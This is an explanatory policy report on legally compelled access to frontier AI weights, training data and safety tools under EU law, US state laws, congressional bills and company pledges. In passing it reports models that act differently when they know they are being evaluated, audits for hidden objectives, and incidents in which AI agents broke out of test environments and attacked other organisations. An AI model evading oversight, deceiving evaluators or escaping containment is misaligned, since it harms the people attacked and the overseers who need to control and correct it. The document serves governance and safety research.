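# Compelled access to frontier AI models and safety tools, and its effects on safety research

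## What could be compelled, from whom and for whom

Compelled access, in AI policy, is access to a model or its supporting materials that a statute, a regulator or a court requires a developer to give. Frontier models are general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable at their date. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build these models and keep the inner workings of their best ones private. Outside researchers study the safety of these models on whatever terms the developers offer. The debate is over whether a legal duty to share would lead to more safety research or less.

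A dispute over outside evaluators' access to OpenAI illustrates the present arrangement. In September 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). On 16 November Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, announced in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that six of its staff would work inside the company for four months. They would investigate whether OpenAI's models try to subvert the mechanisms meant to control them, and whether training gives them a reason to. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported that OpenAI kept the right to withhold material on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property.

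By early December the dispute was public. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the assessment as covering only one part of one model's training. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, replied that Meinke had misrepresented an opening offer and that Apollo could ask for more. He said assessors already had access to the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for its answers. According to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), neither side identified a specific request that OpenAI had refused, so outsiders cannot tell how much it held back. Apollo could negotiate and complain, but no statute entitled it to more access.

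A university group with the same question has less access. Harrington and Vermeulen (2024), in *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, looked at six developers and found that each controls its own access programme and can favour research that suits its priorities or threatens its business less. A university group can usually send a model prompts and read the answers. That is a weak test for hidden aims, because a model that recognises a test may behave well during it (Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI had found that models behave differently when they are aware of being evaluated). *AI Deception* (2025) lists three ways to audit for a hidden objective: search the training data for whatever might have rewarded deception, try to draw the objective out in conversation, or examine the model's weights and activations. The university group can use only the second method.

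### The assets

Model weights are the numerical parameters that a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can share it and, with enough computing power, run the model or retrain it to remove its refusals. Once a developer has let the public download the weights, it cannot recall the copies.

Training data is the material the model learned from, including the examples developers use late in training to shape its behaviour. Anyone who has it can trace a behaviour to a possible source or look for material that should not be in it. Researchers who audited LAION-5B, an open image dataset used to train several image models, found child sexual abuse material in it. A competitor with the data and enough computing power could also train its own model. Leading developers withhold the data for competitive reasons and, as Harrington and Vermeulen point out, because illegal or copyrighted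 content in it could expose them to legal action.

Safety tools are the software, data and methods that people use to test, monitor, interpret or restrain a model. Some work on any model, such as an evaluation suite, which consists of tasks and a scoring rule. A misuse classifier that reads only the text going in and out will also transfer, with some retuning. Other tools work only with the model they were built for. A linear probe, for example, is a small detector that looks for signs of something like deception inside a model. It computes a score $s = w \cdot h$, where $h$ is the list of numbers inside the model at one point in its processing and $w$ is a list of weightings that the probe's makers fitted to that model. The same positions in $h$ stand for different things in another model, so the score would be meaningless there. Another developer could reuse the method for fitting $w$ but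 would have to fit it again to its own model. A rival who received the probe without the model would gain little from it, though an attacker might learn what the developer is watching for.

A duty to share would affect different developers depending on the asset. Developers of open-weight models already let anyone download the weights, but they may not have released their training data. TechTarget's *A legal minefield* cites a May 2026 survey of 68 models by Stephen O'Grady of the analyst firm RedMonk. Of the 40 that were not closed, none qualified as open-source AI under a typology that the G7 governments published the next month; all were classed as "open weights" or "weights available". A duty covering training data could therefore affect firms with a reputation for openness as well as closed ones.

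### Levels of access

At the shallowest level, which evaluators call black-box access, a researcher sends queries and reads outputs. The developer can enrich this access, for instance by showing the model's written reasoning or by supplying a version not trained to refuse requests, but it remains a slow way to find rare behaviour. Suppose a model gives a certain dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries. A researcher who sees only outputs will need about 10,000 queries, on average, to see that answer once, but one who can read the probability the model assigns to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) can calculate the answer's likelihood from a single pass over it. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classes access to these probabilities as grey-box access, an intermediate level that gives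 a partial view into the model.

Fine-tuning means training the model further on examples the researcher chooses. It can reveal abilities that refusal training has hidden, and so gives a better idea of the worst that others could do with the model. Many developers sell a basic form of it through an API, the interface that outside software uses to call the model.

Deeper access lets researchers read internal activations, the numbers that the model computes on its way from prompt to answer (the $h$ of the probe above). Interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's behaviour by what happens inside it, depends on activations. Yet Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) observe in *Surrogate Fidelity* that the APIs of most widely used language models expose token probabilities at best. Full white-box access, in Charnock and colleagues' terms, also lets researchers alter activations,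 read gradients (which show how a small change inside the model would change its output) and fine-tune the model towards any goal they can write as a formula.

A developer can offer all of these methods, even white-box ones, through an API or on its own premises while the weights stay on its servers. This is called structured access, meaning use through a controlled interface that the developer can log and switch off. Someone who has the weights can use every method above indefinitely and without monitoring. Access and release of the weights are therefore very different demands to make of a company, though much of the public argument treats them as the same.

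Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured access for third-party research on frontier AI models*, found that lack of access often limits research, but that the access required varies greatly from one field to the next. Evaluators also need enough time with a model. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, 20 business days counts as adequate for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo and the British government's testers had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

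### The recipients

*Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) describes any access decision by what the developer shares, how, and with which group. Four groups of recipients are relevant to compelled access.

A government evaluator is a public body that tests models, such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Its access can be as insecure as anyone else's. In September 2026, ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reported that Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing of Mythos 5.1 but had included comparable American bodies.

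A vetted researcher is an outsider whom the developer or an authority has approved under stated conditions. OpenAI's four assessors of November 2026 meet this definition, though OpenAI chose them itself. Besides Apollo, they are METR, known for measuring what AI agents can do; Goodfire, an interpretability company; and Transluce. Transluce writes in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its staff will spend six weeks on site reviewing the company's internal alignment evaluations. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes all four projects but objects that none checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

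A rival developer has the skill to use almost anything it receives and a commercial reason to use it for purposes other than safety. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic gave each other access to less-guarded versions of their models for safety tests. TechCrunch's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models* reports that Anthropic cut off a different OpenAI team's access shortly afterwards, alleging a breach of its ban on using Claude to improve competing products. OpenAI's co-founder Wojciech Zaremba said the two events were unrelated. One partial remedy is a "clean team", the term *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses for staff who may see confidential material but take no part in competitive decisions.

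The public is everyone else, attackers included.

| | Government evaluator | Vetted researcher | Rival developer | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Weights** | The UK institute tested GPT-6 Astra before release, ITPro reports | METR may sample versions of a model from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, thezvi reports | OpenAI and Anthropic exchanged API access for safety tests | Anyone may download Meta's Llama models, under licence terms that TechTarget describes as restrictive |
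| **Training data** | EU law makes developers keep a description of their datasets on file | Apollo sees training data relevant to its questions | Hypothetical: a court makes a dominant developer license its data to a competitor | LAION-5B |
| **Safety tools** | The White House made developers send safety-test results to the Commerce Department, as Harrington and Vermeulen record | Transluce reviews OpenAI's alignment evaluations | Hypothetical: a competitor receives a misuse classifier under a compulsory licence | Public benchmarks |

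In the row for weights, only the example for the public clearly involves handing over the file. In the others, the recipient used a model that, as far as anyone has reported, stayed with its developer. Both hypothetical entries fall under rival developers, where a duty to share would most disadvantage the developer that has to share.

### The legal instruments

A statutory access duty specifies a class of people and the material they may demand. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to give data to researchers who study them, and two campaign groups have used it to ask Microsoft for data on how the public uses its Copilot assistant.

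A compulsory licence is permission from the state to use protected material without the owner's consent, usually for a fee. It stops the owner from suing but does not by itself give the licensee anything the owner has kept secret. This is a serious limit when the asset is a file on a company's servers.

An antitrust duty to deal obliges a dominant firm to supply a rival or customer. The usual argument for imposing this duty is that the firm controls an essential facility, an input that rivals need and cannot reasonably duplicate. That argument does not easily cover a safety researcher who does not compete with any firm.

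A disclosure rule requires a developer to publish facts about an asset but not to hand it over. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires a public summary of the content used in training. Voluntary disclosure can lack detail. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gave OpenAI a score of 0 on data acquisition methods, where the company's documents named only broad sources such as the public internet, partners and users.

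These instruments would override different things depending on the right that the developer holds. A patent lets an inventor stop others from making, using or selling an invention for a limited term, generally 20 years from filing. In exchange, the inventor must publish how it works. Anyone can therefore read about a patented safety method, but they need permission to use it.

Copyright protects original expression, including computer code, but not ideas or methods. Whether it covers model weights is unsettled. Michael Dolan of the Linux Foundation told TechTarget that a weights file is "basically data" with no copyrightable work in it. The counterargument is that people choose the data, design and training that produce the weights, even though a machine computes each one. Companies license weights as if they held some right in them. The Linux Foundation's own model licence grants copyright,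 patent, database and trade secret rights, so that the licence works whichever of them turns out to apply.

A trade secret is information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Protection has no fixed term but ends when the secret becomes public, and it does not bar competitors who work out the same information independently. Closed weights and unpublished training data fit this category best, so a compelled transfer of either would mostly be a transfer of trade secrets.

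### Two predictions

Economists call a good non-rival if one person can use it without leaving less of it for others. An evaluation suite is non-rival because a second laboratory can run it without depriving the first, whereas an hour on a particular chip can go to only one user. A good is excludable if law or secrecy can prevent others from using it. Closed weights are excludable because the developer decides who gets access through the interface. Most safety tools are non-rival and, until someone publishes them, excludable.

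Supporters of compelled access argue that when a tool is non-rival, so that another laboratory can use it at almost no extra cost, withholding it prevents research that someone could have done. Kembery and colleagues add that if today's models carry little risk and later ones carry more, the present may be the critical period for safety research, and restricting access would waste it. *Model access for third parties*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that access matters about equally for using an AI to speed up one's work and for studying the AI itself. On this view, a duty to share would produce more safety research, much of it from people who cannot run the experiments at all today.

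Opponents argue that a developer pays for classifiers and interpretability teams partly because it can keep the results from competitors. Even Charnock and colleagues, who think the benefits of wider access might outweigh the drawbacks, accept that full disclosure risks exposing data-curation and safety-training methods that competitors could replicate. If the law stopped developers from keeping their results to themselves, they might build fewer tools or write less down. Safety research would then shrink inside the companies, where the frontier models are.

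These two predictions concern different people's work, so both could come true. Total safety research would then rise only if outsiders added more than developers cut. The result may differ between an evaluation suite that any laboratory can run and a probe that works only on the model it was built for.

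## Access that the law already requires

As of December 2026, no AI law requires a developer to give its weights, training data or safety tools to a rival, or to a researcher pursuing their own question. The European Commission has the broadest power in force. It can require a developer to give its officials and the experts it appoints access to a model, including the weights. American state laws require developers to publish documents and report incidents. Congress is considering several bills on audits and testing but has passed none.

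### What the European Commission can demand

Under *Article 91* of the EU's AI Act (European Commission consolidated text), the Commission can start by requesting the technical documentation that providers of general-purpose models must keep under the Act, and any other information it needs to check compliance. A panel of independent scientists advises the Commission and can ask it to send such a request, but cannot send one itself.

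*Article 92*, in the European Commission's text, goes further by letting the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, evaluate a model directly. The office must first consult a board of member-state representatives. It can then act if the documents were not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. An alert from the scientific panel can trigger an evaluation. The provider must give the office access to the model through an API or other technical means, "including source code".

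The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since August, sets the rules for applying Article 92. It lists what a decision may require: API access, internal access, source code, model weights (which Article 92 does not mention), the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the means to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. Access may extend to everything the provider's own employees have. That covers almost all of the white-box methods described earlier. The regulation does not specify whether the Commission could take a copy of the weights away or would have to work on the provider's servers.

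The Commission can also make the provider switch off any logging of the evaluators' activity, as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require it. Under ordinary structured access, the developer keeps such logs as a safeguard against misuse. But a developer could also use them to see exactly which tests the regulator runs, and then train a model to pass them.

The Commission can have outside experts carry out evaluations on its behalf. It normally selects them through an open call, but it can appoint members of the scientific panel directly. When judging the experts' independence, it must consider any contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. This could create an awkward choice for organisations such as Apollo and METR, because their work inside OpenAI gives them experience that few others have but could also count against them if the Commission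 wanted them to evaluate OpenAI.

The confidentiality rules in Article 78 of the Act require officials and experts to protect trade secrets, expressly including source code. Both groups must request only strictly necessary data and delete it once they no longer need it. Appointed experts must also maintain security protocols, and the Commission can dismiss those who don't.

A developer's secrets could reach a competitor's outside advisers by one narrow route. If the Commission opens proceedings that could end in a fine, the accused company's outside lawyers and technical experts may see the whole file without redactions, including documents that other firms supplied. They may not pass the contents to their client. Until three years after the investigation, they must tell the Commission if they go to work for the company or another firm in the same markets. The Commission can withhold a document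 in exceptional cases.

The European Commission's text of *Article 101* sets a maximum fine of 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for a provider that refuses access intentionally or through negligence. The 3% limit applies once turnover passes €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. In urgent cases, the Commission can also keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it finds an apparent infringement and a risk of serious damage.

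These powers probably do little to discourage developers from building safety tools, since the material goes to an authority that sells no models. They also do little for outside research, because an appointed expert works on the Commission's question and must keep what they learn confidential. Another laboratory can build on the findings only if the Commission publishes them. Article 92 gives no right of access to a university group that wants to look for hidden objectives in a frontier model.

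### Outside evaluators under the EU code of practice

The EU provisions closest to researcher access are in the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, a voluntary document that sets out one way to comply with the AI Act. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a METR guide for laboratory staff, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories to the code's safety chapter. Meta declined to sign, so it must show by other means that it complies with the Act, and it may receive more requests for information and access.

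Before releasing a new frontier model, a signatory should have qualified outside evaluators test it and should give them what its own evaluation team would need. As Kodama and Chen summarise it, this may include internal activations, token probabilities, the model's written reasoning and a version with minimal safeguards, provided that this access is compatible with keeping the model secure. Evaluators should also have adequate documentation, which may cover training data and earlier test results. The code recommends allowing 20 business days for testing. The Commission could not yet enforce any of these provisions when outside testers briefly examined Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025.

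Under a separate commitment, Measure 3.5 of the code, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access after release to the most capable version on the market, its chains of reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. They may not train on the evaluators' queries without permission. They also promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators for testing a model or publishing what they find. An evaluator loses this protection by, for example, deliberately disrupting the service, misusing confidential user data or ignoring the developer's disclosure procedure. That procedure may not delay publication by more than 30 business days, except in unusual cases, such as when publishing a finding would itself increase the risk.

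The code's exceptions to outside evaluation are wide. A developer can skip it if its new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already gone through the process. It can also skip outside testing before launch if it searched early for qualified evaluators and found none, though it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. The developer also writes the criteria for choosing evaluators. The code therefore gives some researchers good terms once a developer has accepted them, but does not help researchers whom every developer rejects.

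How much of this the law requires is debatable. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told journalists in November that using outside experts to test a very capable model is an obligation under the AI Act, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Article 55, which sets the duties for the most capable models, requires providers to evaluate them and run adversarial tests, but it does not require outsiders to do this. That commitment comes from the code, and a company that has not signed it could try to argue that thorough internal testing is enough.

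### What the Commission has used since August 2026

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, and it sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, dates the requests to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mätzler adds that providers of the most capable models received extra questions. One set of requests covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training content and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

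On 6 November the Commission sent more questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, about incidents in which their AI agents had broken out of test environments and attacked other organisations. Virkkunen told ECO that the companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes do not know what their agents are doing. This limits any power to request documents, since a developer cannot hand over a record of something it failed to notice. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

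In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who expected formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers. The Commission has not announced any use of Article 92, so nobody yet knows how a developer would respond to a demand for its weights. Three campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers have urged EU leaders to back the full range of powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market.

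It is also unclear whether the Act covers a model that its developer is still testing. Some lawyers say that it applies only to models already on the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports a Commission official as saying that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they take effect if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened when OpenAI's agents attacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face. On that reading, the Commission would usually have to wait until a model is released or escapes before applying the rules. Research on how a model acquires hidden aims needs access earlier, during training.

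### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53 covers developers that have used at least $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations to train a model, and it places stricter duties on those that also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. These large developers must publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how they assess catastrophic risks, work with third parties and protect their model weights. They can redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security.

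Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Large developers must also send the office summaries, quarterly by default, of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of their models. This requirement covers models the public has never used, which EU law may not, but the state receives only the developer's summary. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is small compared with an EU fine based on turnover.

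SB 53's provisions on model weights concern only their security. A developer must explain how it prevents the unauthorised transfer of unreleased weights, and must report weight theft that leads to death or injury. No provision requires a developer to share weights with anyone.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is largely similar to California's SB 53. Kodama and Chen note that it gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, instead of 15 days, and requires more detail in their frameworks. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report on putting SB 53 into practice, counts Illinois's SB 315 among the frameworks that California's law inspired. All three states' measures have companies disclose how they manage risk and let public bodies check the claims, but none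 makes a developer release its weights. Another California law, AB 2013, requires a public summary of training data, and xAI has challenged it in court.

### Bills in Congress

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require wider access to a developer's assets than any other federal bill. It has not become law. The Department of Energy would run a testing programme for advanced AI systems, and developers would have to give the department their code, training data and weights on request, along with details of training and model design. A developer could not deploy a system without taking part, and violations would carry a penalty of at least $1 million a day. Independent researchers would gain no access of their own.

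In September 2026, opponents in the Senate blocked another proposal, which would have created an AI Safety Board with access to new models 45 days before their release.

The FRONTIER Act, which was still before lawmakers in September, would have a private, independent auditor judge whether a company's safety protocols were rigorous enough to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. Developers would also have to publish reports on their models and disclose incidents. The bill's sponsors are Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. OpenAI supports the audit requirement but has not endorsed the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

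Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar were working on a different draft that month. It would require developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks and would let the government block the release of an unsafe model, subject to challenge in court. Klobuchar wanted any agreement to require developers to work with government experts on testing. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the negotiators disagreed over who should run the tests and had not published a text.

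Anthropic has written a bill and shared it with members of Congress, though it was still a private draft on 5 November. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce would regularly review each large developer and its models. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill would have 72 hours to report it to the department. Only the department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to stop the model. It would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

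Both the Senate draft and Anthropic's would override some state AI laws, including, in Anthropic's case, rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. A federal audit duty could therefore replace some of the disclosure that California now requires, and researchers would gain on balance only if the auditors published at least as much. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections. Bills that have not passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and supporters will have to reintroduce them.

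### Pledges to embed outside evaluators

Companies have promised more than American law requires. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting outside evaluators. Sam Altman said that OpenAI would match the commitment, and the disputed pilot with Apollo and the other assessors followed in November.

California's SB 53 offers a way to make such a promise binding. A large developer's published framework must cover its work with third parties, and the developer can face a civil penalty for breaking that framework. If OpenAI wrote "employee-like access" into its framework and then withheld that access, the state could fine it. The guarantee is weak because OpenAI could revise the framework, as long as it published the change and its reasons within 30 days. But publicly withdrawing the promise might harm a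 company more than the fine would.

### When the government restricted access

Government has also used its power to restrict access. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to "suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by any foreign national", including foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own employees. The stated grounds were national security, and the order came during a disagreement over a way around the models' safeguards. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that Anthropic suspended access for all customers because it could not easily separate the people covered from everyone else. Shortly afterwards, OpenAI accepted government vetting of each customer for GPT-5.6, then its latest model, according to Dawn.

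Ten days before the order to Anthropic, the White House issued an executive order under which companies can voluntarily give the government access to certain new models before any other outsider. The threshold that determines which models qualify is classified. RUSI contrasts this with the EU, where the legal basis for an evaluation is public. RUSI also doubts that participation is really voluntary for a company in a weak position with Washington. The government had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over the use of its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

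The June order exposes a problem for any compelled-access law outside the United States. If the Commission demanded access to a model that the US government had closed to foreigners, the developer would have to break either American export rules or EU law, and refusing the Commission could bring a fine of up to 3% of turnover. No such conflict has yet arisen. A foreign researcher working through an API has even less protection, because a single letter can end a project halfway through. Open-weight models avoid that risk once downloaded, and Dawn found that the June restrictions increased businesses' interest in them.

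### Coverage in December 2026

The table uses the assets and recipients set out earlier. It leaves out the EU's Digital Services Act and the orders that make Google share search data with competitors, since neither is an AI access law.

| | Government evaluator | Vetted researcher | Rival developer | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Weights** | In force: Article 92. Bill: Hawley and Blumenthal | In force: experts appointed by the Commission. The EU code offers use of the model to evaluators the developer accepts | Nothing | Nothing |
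| **Training data** | In force: documentation under Article 91. Bill: the data itself, under Hawley and Blumenthal | EU code: may form part of an accepted evaluator's documentation | Nothing | In force: summaries only, in the EU and California |
| **Safety tools** | In force: EU documentation and California's risk summaries; no express duty to hand over the tools | EU code: may include earlier test results. Bill: audits of safety protocols under the FRONTIER Act | Nothing | In force: California's published frameworks, which describe safety practices without supplying the tools |

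## Four positions on compelled access

Current law gives public authorities some access to frontier models but gives rival developers and the public almost none. Some critics would require developers to publish a version of their models for everyone, or at least to share their work with one another. Others would require developers to open their models only to vetted researchers. Opponents of compulsion expect either requirement to weaken investment and expose secrets. A fourth group would encourage cooperation by removing legal obstacles or offering developers something in return.

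### A broad duty to share

In *Position*, Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025) propose requiring any laboratory that releases a frontier model to also publish an "analog model", a small open model made with the same data and methods, for outsiders to study in place of the large one. The frontier weights would stay private. Upadhyay and colleagues argue that safety laws keep failing in the United States because politicians believe they must choose between safety and innovation, and that a stock of open models would give the country more of both.

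An analog would have between 0.5% and 5% of the frontier model's parameters, so a model with 1 trillion parameters would need an analog with 5 billion to 50 billion. The developer would train the analog on the same data and objectives as the frontier model, and then use distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger one. One to three months after deploying the frontier model, the developer would publish the analog's weights, a general description of the training data, notes on the architecture and enough of the training code for others to repeat the process. The licence would have to be permissive, though it could forbid military or surveillance uses.

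The delay would give the developer time to look for dangerous behaviour in the frontier model and to check that the analog would not help people misuse it. Releases would be voluntary or subsidised in the first year and compulsory after that. Regulators could fine a company that failed to comply, or suspend its future releases. Upadhyay and colleagues suggest enforcing the duty in the United States through the Export Control Reform Act. That act lets the government restrict technology transfers, so using it to force publication would probably need new legislation.

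Upadhyay and colleagues estimate the cost of an analog with 8 billion parameters, using Amazon's list price of about $12.29 per hour for one GPU (the type of chip used for AI training). Training takes 5,700 GPU hours and costs $70,053. Distillation adds $12,290, safety training $8,603, and three years of hosting $1,813. The total is $92,759, which they put at about 0.1% of the cost of training a frontier model. They double that share to 0.2% to allow for staff.

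This estimate is probably too low for the model they describe. The computing cost of training on the same data rises roughly in proportion to model size, so an analog with 0.5% to 5% of the parameters should cost about 0.5% to 5% as much to train. Their percentage implies a $93 million frontier run, which would put the analog at roughly $0.5 million to $5 million. Upadhyay and colleagues acknowledge the rule but reply that the analog can reuse the main run's data preparation and other infrastructure. That reuse doesn't reduce GPU time, which makes up 98% of their estimate. Still, a company that can afford the main run can afford $5 million, and would worry more about losing secrets and sales.

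The proposal relies on a wide size range to protect secrecy. Someone who downloads an 8-billion-parameter analog learns only that the frontier model has between 160 billion and 1.6 trillion parameters. But the analog will also have learned from the frontier model's outputs, and American developers already complain that Chinese competitors train models this way without permission. To argue that sales would not suffer, Upadhyay and colleagues point to Meta, which reported no measurable loss of API revenue after releasing its Llama models. This is weak evidence about companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, because Meta earns most of its money from advertising. They also cite American generic-drug law, under which drug companies disclose formulas and trial results but keep their profits. But a generic manufacturer normally has to wait for the patent to expire, while an analog would be due within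 three months.

The proposal would fail if findings from small models did not hold in much larger ones, and Upadhyay and colleagues accept that some behaviour may appear only at frontier scale. All four work at Martian, an AI company that could use the released models itself. One of them, Narmeen Oozeer, also led one of the two main studies they cite to show that findings transfer.

An informal proposal called "Regulated Source" would make AI developers share their code and technical knowledge with each other but not with the public. A regulator, which could be a government agency, an international body or a professional association, would publish standards for organisations that want to build AI, and those that met them would gain access to what the others share. The nearest precedent is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities and helps countries use nuclear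 technology peacefully but has no power to pass one company's technology to another.

The purpose is to slow the race between developers. A company that must share each advance with approved competitors gains less from making it first, so it has less reason to cut corners. But it would also gain less from building a new misuse classifier, so supporters would need to explain why the duty would discourage racing more than it discourages safety work.

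Critics replied that the scheme came close to nationalising AI and would concentrate power further, since nobody could develop a model without the regulator's permission. Its supporters answered that sharing would spread the technology among more organisations than have it now. That would depend on the entry standards, because strict ones would protect the code from misuse but limit sharing to a few organisations.

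*An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, a law review article from Yale, starts from market power instead of safety. A few companies control the chips, the cloud computing and the best models, and everyone who builds an application depends on them. American law has long dealt with this kind of dependence in railways and telephone networks, and the article proposes applying some of the same rules to AI. Under an equal-access rule, a company offering a foundation model (a general-purpose model that others build on) would have to serve nearly every customer on similar terms and could not favour its own applications. A regulator might also set prices that gave the company a reasonable return on its investment.

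The article argues for rules made in advance because antitrust cases take years and American courts have narrowed the relevant doctrines. It also predicts that the rules will increase innovation, arguing that internet applications flourished when regulators stopped the owners of communications networks from favouring their own services. This is evidence about companies that build on a network, but it does not show how much the network's owner will invest once it has to serve competitors, which is the worry about AI developers.

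Safety researchers would gain from equal access mainly as customers. A developer could no longer close a critic's account while serving everyone else, but the critic would get only what other customers get, which is usually the ability to send prompts and receive answers. The rule could also make it harder to turn away suspicious users, depending on which exceptions the regulator allowed. The article also suggests that competitors might have to share their methods for removing personal information and duplicates from training data, which is the closest it comes to compelled sharing of safety tools.

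### A duty limited to vetted researchers

Researchers who can run experiments on a model hosted by its developer may not need the weights. In *Structured access for third-party research on frontier AI models*, Bucknall and Trager call for "minimally sufficient access", the least access that lets outsiders do their work. This responds to developers' reasons for keeping models closed, which are partly commercial and partly a fear of misuse. They recommend a "research API", separate from the commercial one. GovAI, the research institute that published their work, told a US government consultation that such an API should have several tiers based on trust, according to NTIA's *AI System Access for Researchers and Other Third Parties*.

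Developers could build a research API voluntarily, but GovAI's *Sharing Powerful AI Models* suggests that governments could require that outsiders be able to study any model deployed at scale. That wording excludes models that are still in training or used only within a company, so it would not have settled Apollo's dispute with OpenAI over access to training.

Supporters of limited access differ on how much they want. The essay *Model access for third parties* sets a goal of "model access parity", in which outside safety researchers can do almost as much with a model as the developer's own staff. A survey of how a model answers medical questions would need far less than parity, while a search for hidden objectives might need nearly that much. A law requiring only the minimum access a study needs would also have to specify who decides what is sufficient. If the developer decides, researchers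 will be in much the same position as Apollo was.

Security is the main objection to deep access, even when no weights are transferred. RUSI's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, written for defence and security organisations, recommends that governments and companies not let security concerns impede evaluations critical to safety. This recommendation is notable because RUSI is a defence think tank and has no obvious reason to play down the danger of theft.

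Researchers can also face penalties for testing models they already have access to. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the policies of seven AI developers and found that none fully protected outside testers. A researcher who tests a chatbot's safeguards by trying to make it give dangerous instructions may be breaking the terms of service, and the company can then close the account or threaten to sue. Klyman and colleagues, who are mostly at Stanford, MIT and Princeton, say they met such obstacles in their own research. More than 350 researchers and campaigners signed their March 2024 open letter asking for protection.

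Klyman and colleagues want two kinds of "safe harbor", or protection for people who follow stated rules. The legal kind would stop companies from suing good-faith researchers under American laws on computer hacking and on breaking digital locks. The risk is real. When the New York Times sued OpenAI, the company sought to have the case dismissed by alleging that the newspaper's research on ChatGPT had amounted to hacking. The technical kind would stop companies from suspending vetted researchers' accounts or limiting how many queries they can send. Klyman and colleagues want companies to adopt both voluntarily, and legislators to require them if companies do not.

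Researchers can be hard to tell from attackers, since both may send the same prompts. Klyman and colleagues suggest that independent reviewers approve some researchers in advance and reconsider disputed suspensions. Protection would cover only people who obey the law and report flaws responsibly, and a court could check this afterwards. Copyright law offers a precedent, since security researchers won an exemption from the American ban on breaking digital locks.

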